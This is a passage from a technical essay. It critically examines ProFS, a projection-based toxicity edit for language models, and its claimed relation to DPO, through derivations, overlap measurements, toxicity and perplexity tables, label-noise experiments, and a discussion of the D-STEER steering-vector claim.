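Step 3 keeps the edit from damaging the model's ordinary language. To see what a direction represents, Uppaal and colleagues took its dot product with every output embedding and listed the highest-scoring tokens. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the top tokens for the corpus mean were punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". Those for the first two singular vectors were mostly swear words and insults, while the third and fourth gave topic words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization". When they skipped step 3, the edited model wrote nonsense, and its perplexity was 94.9 instead of 32.5.

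Setting the number of directions $k$ too high removes useful abilities. The researchers narrowed the range of $k$ with ScreeNot, a statistical method for choosing the rank of a noisy matrix, and then chose a value by cross-validation. They used two directions for GPT-2 medium and ten for larger models.

The subspace has a close relation to the difference of means. If $\bar d$ is the average row of $T$ and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the rows, then

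$$\frac{1}{N}T^\top T = \bar d\,\bar d^\top + S$$

and the singular vectors in $V$ are the eigenvectors of this matrix. The vector $\bar d$ is the toxic-minus-non-toxic difference of means without its component along $\mu$. When $\bar d$ is long compared with the spread of the rows, the first singular vector is nearly parallel to it. When $\bar d$ is short, the singular vectors follow the directions in which the differences vary most.

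The edit therefore depends on how $\mu$ is defined. The online explanation defines it as the mean of the difference matrix. Taken literally, this definition would make every row of $T$ perpendicular to the difference of means, so the edit would leave that direction untouched. The paper's algorithm uses the mean of the non-toxic hidden states, which avoids the problem.

### The factor model and the recovery bound

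Factor analysis explains many measured quantities by a few hidden ones. Uppaal and colleagues assume that the hidden states of each pair have this form:

$$h_i^{\text{tox}} = a_i^{\text{tox}}\mu + Bf_i + Cc_i + u_i^{\text{tox}}, \qquad h_i^{\text{non}} = a_i^{\text{non}}\mu + Cc_i + u_i^{\text{non}}$$

The columns of $B$ are toxic directions, and $f_i$ gives the amount of each in the toxic text. The matrix $C$ and the vector $c_i$ represent context, such as the topic, in the same way. The $u$ terms are noise, and the scalars $a_i$ give the amount of the corpus mean in each text.

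Subtraction removes the shared context, and step 3 removes the corpus mean. If $B^*$ denotes $B$ without its components along $\mu$, the matrix $T$ becomes

$$T = F(B^*)^\top + G$$

where the rows of $F$ are the factors $f_i$ and $G$ contains the remaining noise. Without noise, the first $k$ singular vectors span exactly the columns of $B^*$, provided that the toxic factors vary enough to reveal all $k$ directions. With noise, the error has an upper bound:

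$$\lVert P - P_{B^*} \rVert \leq \frac{\kappa_k \lVert G \rVert}{\sigma_k\left(F(B^*)^\top\right)}$$

The left-hand side is the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces. On the right, $\lVert G\rVert$ is the largest singular value of the noise, $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the signal, and $\kappa_k$ is a constant. The bound follows from the Davis–Kahan and Wedin theorems, which limit how far noise can rotate singular vectors.

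For one toxic direction and independent standard normal noise, the numerator grows like $\sqrt N + \sqrt D$ and the denominator typically grows like $\sqrt N \sqrt D$, so the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt N + 1/\sqrt D$. Hidden states in GPT-2 medium have 1,024 components, so this sum is about 0.17 for 50 pairs and 0.08 for 500. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so these values can be used to compare the bound at different sample sizes but not to estimate the size of the error.

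The model assumes that both texts in a pair have the same context, but the data don't fully satisfy this. In one sample pair, both texts begin with "National netball associations have", but the preferred text continues with a policy on investigations and the rejected text with the cancellation of a tournament. The texts differ in topic, and neither is toxic. Such differences probably explain why the third and fourth singular vectors contain topic words, which should have cancelled if the contexts matched. Keeping only two directions excludes these vectors in layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, but keeping ten in a larger model may include some topic directions.

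The model also assumes that the toxic directions are absent from non-toxic text. The algorithm cannot check this, because it uses only the differences between toxic and non-toxic embeddings. A direction found only in the non-toxic texts, perhaps one that expresses politeness, would also enter $P$, and the edit would remove it.

*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. A feed-forward layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of its MLP-value matrix. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, some of these vectors promoted swear words when their weights were negative and harmless tokens when positive, and projection removes both effects.

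The same work adds a factor $\alpha$ to the toxic term, so that $Bf_i$ becomes $\alpha Bf_i$, to represent how strongly each layer expresses toxicity. When $\alpha$ is below one, this multiplies the signal in the recovery bound by $\alpha$, so a layer with $\alpha = 0.1$ has a bound ten times as large. Duan and colleagues extracted the leading direction at each layer of Qwen3-0.6B from 500 pairs. The highest-scoring tokens were swear words at layers 21 and 22, but included "Conference" and "Broadcasting" at the last layer. The evidence is weaker for early layers, since scoring a direction against output embeddings ignores what later layers do to it.

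GLOSS collects candidate directions from all layers and scores each by how many of its top tokens appear on a list of bad words. It then builds one subspace from the high-scoring directions and projects it out of the feed-forward weights. Without the scoring step, the edited Qwen3-8B model had a toxicity score of 0.298 instead of 0.253 and a perplexity of 15.2 instead of 11.4. This supports the concern that differences alone yield some directions that have little to do with toxicity.

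### The toxic factor in the DPO gradient

To connect ProFS with DPO, Uppaal and colleagues replace the language model with a single linear layer followed by a softmax:

$$\pi_W(y \mid h) = \frac{\exp(e_y^\top W h)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j^\top W h)}$$

The vector $h$ encodes the text so far, and $e_y$ is again the output embedding of token $y$. For one-token answers, they find that the first DPO gradient with respect to $W$ is proportional to

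$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left( e_{y_i^{\text{tox}}}(h_i^{\text{tox}})^\top - e_{y_i^{\text{non}}}(h_i^{\text{non}})^\top \right)$$

The ProFS paper's formula has the opposite sign. It labels the toxic answer "+" and puts it in the position of the preferred answer in the DPO loss, which would train the model to be more toxic. Neither this error nor the missing factor of 1/2 noted earlier affects the argument, because changing the sign or length of a gradient does not change the subspace it lies in.

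Substituting the factor model into the contribution of one pair, and dropping the index $i$, gives

$$\left(a^{\text{tox}}e_{y^{\text{tox}}} - a^{\text{non}}e_{y^{\text{non}}}\right)\mu^\top + e_{y^{\text{tox}}}(Bf)^\top + \left(e_{y^{\text{tox}}} - e_{y^{\text{non}}}\right)(Cc)^\top + \text{noise}$$

The second term contains the toxic factor $Bf$. A DPO step subtracts a multiple of the average gradient from $W$, which Uppaal and colleagues interpret as a noisy attempt to remove toxic information. They call ProFS "denoised" because it estimates the toxic subspace before removing it.

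The unwanted terms alongside $Bf$ are random noise and the terms with $\mu$ and $Cc$. The noise shrinks as DPO averages over more pairs, but the other terms need not, because they can have non-zero averages. ProFS removes $\mu$ explicitly and relies on subtraction to cancel the context term $Cc$.

Uppaal and colleagues also argue that DPO needs more data because it averages, whereas SVD extracts the subspace directly. The simplest case of the factor model doesn't support this. Suppose there is one toxic direction of length $\sqrt D$, every pair contains the same amount of it, and the noise is standard normal. The plain average of $N$ differences then has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.045 for 500 pairs, and the bound for SVD is no better.

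SVD has a clear advantage over averaging when the toxic factors vary in sign or spread over several directions. If $f_i$ is 1 for half of the pairs and −1 for the other half, the toxic signal cancels out of the average difference but is fully preserved in $T^\top T$. DPO may also need more data because each pair's toxic factor is multiplied by a different output embedding.

### The missing softmax terms

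The gradient above leaves out the derivative of the softmax denominator. The full gradient of a log-probability in this model is

$$\nabla_W \log \pi_W(y \mid h) = \left(e_y - \bar e(h)\right)h^\top$$

where $\bar e(h)$ is again the model's expected output embedding. The complete contribution of one pair is therefore

$$e_{y^{\text{tox}}}(h^{\text{tox}})^\top - e_{y^{\text{non}}}(h^{\text{non}})^\top - \left[\bar e(h^{\text{tox}})(h^{\text{tox}})^\top - \bar e(h^{\text{non}})(h^{\text{non}})^\top\right]$$

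Uppaal and colleagues state that the normalisation factors cancel, which requires the bracket to be zero. This happens when $h^{\text{tox}} = h^{\text{non}}$, and otherwise only by coincidence. But if the two hidden states are equal, the whole expression reduces to

$$\left(e_{y^{\text{tox}}} - e_{y^{\text{non}}}\right)h^\top$$

which contains no difference between hidden states. A toxic factor that is present in one state and absent from the other can't appear here. In the paper's own notation, the vector that predicts the $m$-th token encodes the prompt and the previous $m-1$ tokens of the answer. For a one-token answer it encodes only the prompt, which both answers share.

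The problem also appears if we add the same vector $q$ to every output embedding. All logits then change by the same amount, $q^\top W h$, so the probabilities and the DPO loss stay the same for every $W$, and so must the gradient. But the formula without the bracket gains an extra term, $q(h^{\text{tox}} - h^{\text{non}})^\top$. Choosing a large $q$ could make the apparent effect of the hidden-state difference arbitrarily large without changing the model's behaviour. In the complete formula, $q$ cancels because it is added to both $e_y$ and $\bar e(h)$.

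Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, repeat the derivation for models that describe images. Their method uses the same kind of projection to stop such models from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. The paired inputs contain the same image with a truthful or a false description, so their hidden states do differ. Yang and colleagues write that the normalisation factors are "omitted" instead of cancelled, and they split the gradient for each pair into two parts:

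$$e_{y^+}(h^+ - h^-)^\top + \left(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}\right)(h^-)^\top$$

The ProFS paper calls the first part the feature difference and the second the output difference, and it bases the connection with DPO on the first. In ordinary DPO with one-token answers, the feature difference is zero, so only the output difference remains.

The later explanation by Uppaal and colleagues uses the same output embedding for both texts, which leaves only the feature difference. The corresponding loss would compare the probability of one token in two contexts, whereas DPO compares two answers in the same context.

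Longer answers partly rescue the argument. Once the answers have diverged, each hidden state also encodes the earlier tokens of its own answer, so it can contain a toxic factor. If the factor model holds at these positions, and $r = e_y - \bar e(h)$ for the token that follows, a pair of positions contributes

$$\left(a^{\text{tox}}r^{\text{tox}} - a^{\text{non}}r^{\text{non}}\right)\mu^\top + r^{\text{tox}}(Bf)^\top + \left(r^{\text{tox}} - r^{\text{non}}\right)(Cc)^\top + \text{noise}$$

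This has the same structure as before, with $r$ in place of the output embedding. The toxic factor appears, but its coefficient is close to zero when the model already expects the next toxic token. The argument about hidden-state differences works only for answers of more than one token, although the paper treats the step from one token to many as a matter of notation.

### Input side and output side

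Even in this repaired form, the toxic factor is on the input side of $W$, whereas ProFS applies its projection on the output side. In each term of the gradient, the row vector, here $(Bf)^\top$, corresponds to the input of $W$ and the column vector to its output. Removing the toxic factor from the inputs would require $W(I - P)$, but ProFS computes $(I - P)W$.

These two edits can have opposite effects. Suppose that $W$ swaps the two coordinates of its input and that the toxic direction is $(1, 0)$:

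| Input | Output of $W$ | Output of $W(I-P)$ | Output of $(I-P)W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, toxic | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(0, 1)$, harmless | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

The input-side edit blocks the toxic input. The output-side edit lets it through unchanged and blocks the harmless input.

In a real feed-forward block, $P$ has the right dimensions only for the output side. The MLP-value matrix of GPT-2 medium turns a vector of 4,096 internal activations into a vector of 1,024 components, the same size as the recorded hidden states. Following the derivation would require taking differences between the internal activations and projecting those out of the input side. Huang and Galatolo's search method uses such differences on the input side but doesn't project them out.

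*Nullu* obscures this distinction by changing notation. Yang and colleagues write hidden states as rows when they explain how their edit removes false content, so $(I - P)W$ acts on the input. They switch to columns when they derive the DPO gradient, which makes the same formula act on the output.

A different argument can connect ProFS with the output side of the gradient. In the one-layer model, the column vectors are differences between output embeddings, such as $e_{y^{\text{tox}}} - e_{y^{\text{non}}}$. The leading singular vectors in ProFS have their largest dot products with the embeddings of swear words, so $P$ may capture part of the column vector when the rejected token is a swear word. This argument holds even if the hidden states of the two answers are the same, so it also applies to one-token answers.

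The share of the gradient that $P$ captures has to be measured. A token can rank first among about 50,000 even if only a small part of its embedding lies in the subspace. In a middle layer, the Jacobian of the later layers also transforms the gradient's column vectors, so they are no longer output embeddings. The scoring step in GLOSS makes overlap between the subspace and the gradient more likely, because it selects directions by their dot products with the output embeddings of bad words.

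### Removing a component and taking a gradient step

Suppose that $P$ did capture the whole column side of the gradient. The two updates could still differ in size and sign. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss gives

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{\eta\beta}{2}M$$

where $M$ is the average over pairs of the complete expression above, summed over positions for longer answers. Halving $\eta$ or $\beta$ halves the change. ProFS has neither setting. It changes $W$ by $-PW$, which depends on the current weights and always removes everything the matrix writes into the subspace.

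ProFS does correspond exactly to one gradient step on a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_P(W) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert PW \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The gradient of this loss is $PW$, so a step with learning rate one gives $(I - P)W$ and reaches the minimum. As with the squared-distance objective for the difference of means, no output probability appears in the loss.

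A more serious difference is the effect of swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every pair. The swap exactly reverses the first DPO step. In ProFS, it multiplies every row of $T^0$ by −1, which leaves $T^\top T$ unchanged as long as $\mu$ stays the same. Uppaal and colleagues prove this invariance to explain why ProFS tolerates wrong labels. They also find that the toxic and non-toxic means point in almost the same direction, so recomputing $\mu$ after the swap should make little difference.

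The invariance also limits the correspondence with DPO, because the same projection cannot match two gradient steps that point in opposite directions. ProFS reduces toxicity because of the choice of subspace and the decision to remove it, not because of the record of which answer people preferred. ProFS would be hard to apply to a preference for longer answers, because projecting out a length direction would give no reason to expect longer answers.

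DPO training can also reverse a toxic component in a layer's output, whereas a projection can only remove it. The DPO loss has no term that stops training when the component reaches zero, so later steps can make it negative. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied four models, including GPT-2 medium, and found that toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread across the feed-forward neurons, including two groups that promoted what the researchers call anti-toxicity.

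### The claim that survives

The derivation supports a connection between the subspaces involved in ProFS and DPO, but not between their updates. For answers of several tokens, the first DPO gradient can contain the toxic factor on its input side. The gradient may also overlap on its output side, where ProFS acts, with the subspace that ProFS removes, because that subspace favours toxic tokens. Neither of these makes the ProFS update $-PW$ parallel to a DPO step, so ProFS is not a closed-form version of one. The paper's more cautious phrase, "conceptually similar", is defensible if it refers to this overlap.

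Whether the edit also lowers the DPO loss depends on what the removed output was doing. Let $a_t$ be the input to the MLP-value matrix at position $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to the matrix's output there. Define

$$\rho(y) = \sum_t \delta_t^\top P W a_t$$

This is a first-order estimate of how much the removed output supports answer $y$. Replacing $W$ with $(I-P)W$ changes the DPO loss by approximately

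$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(y^{\text{tox}}) - \rho(y^{\text{non}})\right]$$

The loss falls if the removed output supported the toxic answers more than the non-toxic ones. Anyone with access to the model can estimate the change in loss from one forward and one backward pass per answer. The estimate may be inaccurate because the edit removes a whole component in several layers at once, so measuring the loss after the edit is safer.

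Neither GLOSS nor *Nullu* settles whether ProFS is a denoised DPO step. *Nullu* adopts the derivation with the softmax terms still missing, while Duan and colleagues criticise how ProFS estimates its subspace but do not discuss the derivation. They do show that the choice of subspace matters. Projecting a random subspace of the same size out of Qwen3-8B left the toxicity score at 0.462, compared with 0.452 for the unedited model and 0.253 after GLOSS. The reduction after GLOSS shows that the removed directions contribute to toxic output, but a method can find such directions without following the gradient of a preference loss.

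## Experiments comparing ProFS with DPO

### The share of the DPO gradient inside the subspace

Uppaal and colleagues measured how far the ProFS subspace overlaps with the DPO gradient in GPT-2 medium. Let $\Gamma$ be the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to one layer's MLP-value matrix at the first training step, and let $P$ be the ProFS projection for that layer. Their measure is

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert P\,\Gamma \rVert_F}{\lVert \Gamma \rVert_F}$$

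The ratio is 1 if every column of the gradient lies in the subspace and 0 if every column is perpendicular to it. They calculated it at each layer from 8, 32 and 128 pairs. As a baseline, they replaced $\Gamma$ with matrices of independent normal random numbers.

The overlap is well above chance but well below 1. The vertical axis of Uppaal and colleagues' plot ends just above 0.45, so no layer reaches 0.5. A random matrix would give a ratio of about $\sqrt{k/D}$, or 0.04 for two directions out of 1,024, so the largest ratios are roughly ten times the chance level.

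A ratio of 0.45 means that about 20% of the gradient's squared length ($0.45^2$) lies in the subspace, which is a lot for two directions. But if DPO's first step kept only the part inside the subspace, it would achieve only about 20% of the full step's first-order reduction in loss. The other 80% comes from changes that ProFS does not make.

The ratio also limits how closely the two updates can agree. ProFS changes the weights by $-PW$, and a DPO step changes them by a negative multiple of $\Gamma$. Write $\langle A, B\rangle$ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of two matrices. Because $P$ is a projection, $\langle PW, \Gamma\rangle = \langle PW, P\Gamma\rangle$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

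$$\frac{\left|\langle PW, \Gamma\rangle\right|}{\lVert PW\rVert_F\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert_F} \leq \omega$$

The left-hand side is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two updates. With $\omega$ below 0.5, the angle is more than 60 degrees at every layer. Uppaal and colleagues' measurements do not support the claim in their online explanation that, with enough data, the two methods move the weights in "almost the same direction".

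They base the claim on the ratio rising with the number of pairs, which they attribute to DPO averaging out noise. This is plausible, since noise spread over all 1,024 dimensions lowers the ratio and shrinks as pairs are added. But with more pairs the ratio approaches its value for the noise-free average gradient, and that value can be well below 1. Measurements on several thousand pairs would show where the ratio levels off.

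The ratio also does not depend on the sign of the gradient. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every pair changes $\Gamma$ to $-\Gamma$ but leaves $\omega$ the same, so a dataset that trained the model to prefer toxic text would give an equally high overlap.

The random-matrix baseline is also easy to beat, because hidden states and gradients in language models tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. Two subspaces may therefore overlap only because both favour the dominant directions. A stricter baseline would use a subspace built from pairs of harmless texts on different topics. It would also help to know the highest ratio that any two directions could reach, which follows from the two largest singular values of $\Gamma$. If this maximum were 0.5, ProFS would have found nearly the best pair of directions.

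Both the overlap and the benefit of editing are greater in later layers. Uppaal and colleagues obtained a toxicity score of 26.8% by editing layers 15 to 24, compared with 48.0% for the original model. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised the score to 74.6%. They take the stronger overlap as a further reason to edit only later layers. The stronger overlap also fits the output-side account of the connection with DPO, since the columns of the gradient are closer to differences between output embeddings near the top of the network.

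### Token probabilities layer by layer

In a second comparison, Uppaal and colleagues measured the effects of the two methods instead of their gradients. They replaced layers 11 to $L$ of GPT-2 medium with the corresponding layers of a DPO-trained copy, increasing $L$ one layer at a time up to 24. They then did the same with ProFS-edited layers. At each stage they recorded the average change in probability of the tokens that changed most.

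With both methods, swear words became less likely, while common tokens such as "a", "will" and the quotation mark became more likely. Each extra layer added to the effect, although with ProFS the later layers contributed more. Changing all layers at once had nearly the same effect as adding up the changes from single layers. According to the online explanation, the two patterns are nearly identical, and the methods may influence similar internal mechanisms.

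Much of this similarity would appear with any two methods that reduce toxicity. If the logit of a swear word falls and the other logits stay the same, softmax redistributes the lost probability to the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, so common tokens gain most. One would also expect small changes to be additive, and the average changes here are all within about one percentage point. A more demanding test would compare the two methods prompt by prompt and include tokens unrelated to toxicity.

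The additivity suggests that the edited layers interact only weakly, at least on average, so a first-order analysis can treat them separately. It does not show that the effect within a single layer is linear.

### Toxicity, fluency and the amount of data

The main comparison covers five models. DPO used 2,000 pairs and ProFS used 500, and each result is an average over three random samples of the data. Each cell of the table gives the original model, then DPO, then ProFS:

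| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 / 36.4 / 26.8 | 29.7 / 29.9 / 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 / 36.4 / 30.4 | 7.5 / 7.5 / 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 / 24.0 / 26.0 | 8.2 / 8.4 / 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 / 45.3 / 43.5 | 14.7 / 14.4 / 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 / 43.7 / 37.4 | 13.2 / 14.0 / 14.5 |

ProFS gave a lower toxicity score than DPO on four of the five models. DPO did better on Mistral-SFT, a version of Mistral 7B already trained on example answers with supervised learning. On the four larger models, neither method changed average accuracy across seven question-answering and reasoning tests by more than about one percentage point.

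DPO was a fairly weak baseline on some of these models, lowering toxicity by less than two points on OPT and GPT-J. Uppaal and colleagues ran it with default settings, and on the larger models they trained only small low-rank additions to the weights. For ProFS, they chose the number of directions by cross-validation. Tuning DPO's settings more carefully might have narrowed the gap.

ProFS also had higher perplexity than DPO on every model except OPT, so part of its advantage may come from changing the model more. Toxicity scores alone can be misleading, because the lowest score on GPT-2 medium, 9.9%, came from the edit without the centring step, which left the model writing nonsense. The normal edit appears to reduce fluency less when measured on the models' own output. When a larger GPT-2 model scored their continuations, the perplexity was 18.5 for the original and 19.0 after either DPO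 or ProFS.

ProFS needs far less data than DPO. With 50 preference pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO lowered it only to 47.4%. The subspace ProFS found with 50 pairs was also very similar to the one it found with 500, as the recovery bound would suggest if the noise is moderate.

The results for larger datasets are harder to reconcile with the idea that ProFS is DPO without the noise. If sampling noise were the only difference, DPO should approach ProFS as the number of pairs grows. But DPO's toxicity score was 37.6% with 500 pairs, 37.6% with 1,000 and 36.4% with 2,000, still about ten points above ProFS with 500, so something else must account for most of the gap. One possible cause is that DPO training ended when the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving, which need not be when toxicity is lowest. Another is that ProFS removes a whole component regardless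 of its size, while the loss and the learning rate limit how far DPO changes the weights.

To test preferences other than toxicity, Uppaal and colleagues applied both methods to Mistral 7B with 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. GPT-4o mini compared each modified model's answers with those of the original model. ProFS won 78.2% of its comparisons and DPO won 74.1%. With 500 test prompts, this gap would be about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it. The online explanation describes the two improvements as similar.

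On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that sorts harmful requests by type, the edited Mistral model beat the original in all 19 categories. Its win rate ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. These figures do not include DPO.

### Tests by other researchers

All five models date from 2019 to 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Two later papers by other groups extend the evidence.

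Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, remeasured toxicity in four of the edited models that Uppaal and colleagues had released. The proportional reductions were similar to or larger than the original ones: 55% on GPT-2 medium, 31% on Mistral 7B, 27% on Mistral-SFT and 17% on GPT-J. Perplexity increased by more than first reported on all four models. On Mistral 7B, for example, perplexity rose from 7.7 to 8.9. These results confirm that ProFS reduces toxicity, but they come from the same edited weights and include no DPO models.

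Duan and colleagues applied both methods to newer models, again with 2,000 pairs for DPO and 500 for ProFS. They scored toxicity from 0 to 1 on RealToxicityPrompts and on PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual set. The cells again give the original model, DPO and ProFS:

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | PolygloToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 0.392 / 0.317 | 0.614 / 0.376 / 0.388 | 10.6 / 11.3 / 12.5 |
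| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 0.292 / 0.227 | 0.552 / 0.372 / 0.273 | 9.7 / 9.9 / 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 / 0.275 / 0.296 | 0.643 / 0.293 / 0.183 | 9.7 / 10.7 / 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 / 0.291 / 0.231 | 0.459 / 0.256 / 0.268 | 15.8 / 15.2 / 18.8 |

ProFS had lower toxicity than DPO in five of the eight comparisons and higher toxicity in the other three. It also had higher perplexity and lower fluency scores than DPO on all four models. These results are more mixed than Duan and colleagues suggest when they write that ProFS substantially outperforms DPO. Both methods were baselines for GLOSS, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favour either.

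Which method does better depends on the model and the prompts. On Llama 3.1, DPO did slightly better on one set of prompts and ProFS did much better on the other. If the two methods changed the model in nearly the same way, they would probably succeed and fail on the same prompts, with one perhaps a little stronger throughout. The different rankings suggest that they change the model in different ways, although differences in tuning could also contribute.

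Singh and colleagues also tested a method that is closer to the DPO gradient than ProFS is. They calculated the gradient of a toxic token's log-probability with respect to the final hidden state. For a model that computes logits directly from this state, the gradient is $e_y - \bar e$, and each rejected token contributes this term, with a minus sign, to the DPO descent direction. They collected these gradients for many toxic tokens, used SVD to find their leading directions, and removed some or all of the final hidden state's component along those directions while the model ran.

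On Mistral 7B, this gradient-based projection lowered toxicity from 50.4% to 31.4%, slightly more than ProFS did (34.8%). Applying both lowered it further, to 29.7%. But on GPT-2 medium, the projection lowered toxicity only from 54.3% to 53.9%, while ProFS more than halved it. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control.

Uppaal and colleagues measured their gradient overlap in GPT-2, the same model in which removing directions taken directly from the gradients of toxic tokens had almost no effect. Overlap with such gradients therefore cannot by itself explain why ProFS works. Part of the difference in effect may arise because ProFS alters the feed-forward weights of many layers, while the other projection acts only on the final state.

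### Label noise and the missing preference direction

Preference data usually contain some pairs with the wrong answer marked as preferred. To simulate this, Uppaal and colleagues flipped the labels of some of the 500 pairs and applied both methods to GPT-2 medium. The second column below gives the expected average DPO gradient at the first step when a fraction $p$ of labels is flipped at random. This is $1 - 2p$ times the gradient with no labels flipped, because each flipped pair cancels a correct one.

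| Labels flipped | Expected first gradient, relative to none flipped | Toxicity after DPO (%) | Toxicity after ProFS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 44.6 | 26.7 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 45.8 | 26.8 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 48.0 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 51.4 | 28.2 |

DPO deteriorated faster than expected from its first gradient. With 10% of labels flipped, it lowered toxicity by 5.9 points instead of 10.4. The way the DPO loss weights pairs probably contributes. As training makes non-toxic answers more likely, the implicit reward increasingly ranks the flipped pairs opposite to their labels, and the loss gives those pairs more weight.

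The effect of ProFS barely changed, even with half of the labels flipped. A toxic text was then as likely to be labelled "preferred" as a non-toxic one, so the labels contained no information about which kind of text people prefer. ProFS still lowered toxicity by about 20 points, so it cannot have relied on the labels.

A small example shows why. Take two pairs whose toxic-minus-non-toxic differences are $(2, 0.2)$ and $(1.8, -0.2)$, with the first coordinate representing toxicity. Flipping the label of the second pair changes its difference to $(-1.8, 0.2)$. ProFS depends on the differences through the Gram matrix $T^\top T$, which is the same before and after the flip:

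$$T^\top T = \begin{pmatrix} 7.24 & 0.04 \\ 0.04 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its leading eigenvector is within half a degree of the toxicity axis in both cases. The difference of means moves from $(1.9, 0)$ to $(0.1, 0.2)$, losing almost 90% of its length and ending up 63 degrees from the toxicity axis. A steering vector made from this difference would then mostly change the second coordinate.

Flipping both labels changes the difference of means to $(-1.9, 0)$, so steering with it would do the opposite, and the first DPO step would also reverse. The Gram matrix stays the same, so ProFS still removes the first coordinate.

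The robustness of ProFS to flipped labels and its lack of a preference direction are therefore the same property. If flipping any single pair leaves an edit unchanged, flipping every pair does too, so a preference and its opposite produce the same edit. The experiment stops at 50%, which Uppaal and colleagues treat as the maximum noise because flipping every label returns ProFS to its original behaviour. With DPO, flipping every label should make the model more toxic than it was before training.

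A method can tolerate a minority of wrong labels without discarding the preference direction. For instance, it could find the main direction by SVD and choose the sign that most labelled pairs support. In a large dataset, this would give the right sign with 40% of labels flipped and the wrong one with 60%. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, aim for this weaker kind of robustness by changing the DPO loss using distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on a range of datasets similar to the observed one. Their method still learns from preference labels, so reversing all of them would reverse what it learns.

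Wu and colleagues distinguish errors in ranking a pair from low-quality examples. ProFS is insensitive only to ranking errors. Low-quality pairs, such as those that differ in topic instead of toxicity, add unwanted directions to the Gram matrix however they are labelled.

HH-Golden would allow a more revealing test than toxicity, because both answers in a pair can have features worth keeping. If someone reversed all of its labels, so that the GPT-4 answers counted as worse, DPO would train Mistral 7B towards the answers originally marked as rejected. If the two groups of answers have nearly parallel mean hidden states, as the toxic and non-toxic texts do in GPT-2 medium, ProFS would make almost the same edit as before the reversal, and the edited model would still win about 78% of comparisons with the original model.

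## Whether DPO training amounts to adding one vector

Uppaal and colleagues start from an edit and argue that it resembles a DPO step. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue the converse, that DPO training ends up adding roughly the same vector to the model's hidden states on every prompt. If they are right, a single steering vector could reproduce most of what DPO does, and subtracting it could undo the training.

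### The argument and the measurements

The argument starts from the linear preference margin for one-token answers. Its slope with respect to the final hidden state $h$ is the embedding difference $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$, which Raina and colleagues call the preference vector. They conclude that training pushes hidden states along this vector and reuses nearly the same vector across prompts, so that

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_{\text{ref}}(x) + \alpha v$$

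To test this, they trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two collections of conversations, OASST1 and Anthropic HH, with frozen token embeddings. For each held-out prompt $x_i$ they recorded the final-layer hidden state before and after training. The difference is the shift for that prompt, and $v^\star$ is the mean shift:

$$\Delta_i = h_{\text{DPO}}(x_i) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_i), \qquad v^\star = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i$$

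The cosines between the individual shifts and the mean shift clustered tightly between 0.92 and 0.96. In a matrix with the shifts as its columns, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so one direction accounted for far more of the shifts than any other. The pattern was similar from about layer 22 onward. When the researchers subtracted $\lambda v^\star$ from the trained model's hidden states, its alignment scores fell steadily as $\lambda$ increased, and near $\lambda = 1$ the model behaved almost as it had before training.

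Raina and colleagues call the change "effectively rank-one", but their own figures allow for a sizeable remainder. At a cosine of 0.96 (an angle of 16 degrees), the part of the shift perpendicular to the mean is 28% as long as the whole shift, and at 0.92 it is 39% as long. If the shifts are about equally long, the perpendicular parts make up 8% to 15% of the total squared length. No single further direction can account for more than about 1% of that total, because the second singular value is so small. The remainder must therefore be spread over at least nine further directions at a cosine of 0.96, and about twice as many at 0.92.

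Neither the cosines nor the singular values show whether the shifts have equal lengths. Suppose three prompts have shifts of $0.2v$, $v$ and $3v$. All three have a cosine of 1 with their mean, $1.4v$, and the matrix has rank one. Yet adding $1.4v$ to each state would give the first prompt seven times its actual shift and the third less than half. In their analysis of singular values, Raina and colleagues allow for this by writing the shift as $\alpha(x)v^\star$, where the multiplier $\alpha(x)$ depends on the prompt. This is a weaker claim than saying that DPO adds one vector, because projecting out a single direction would also fit it.

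### A different embedding difference for every pair

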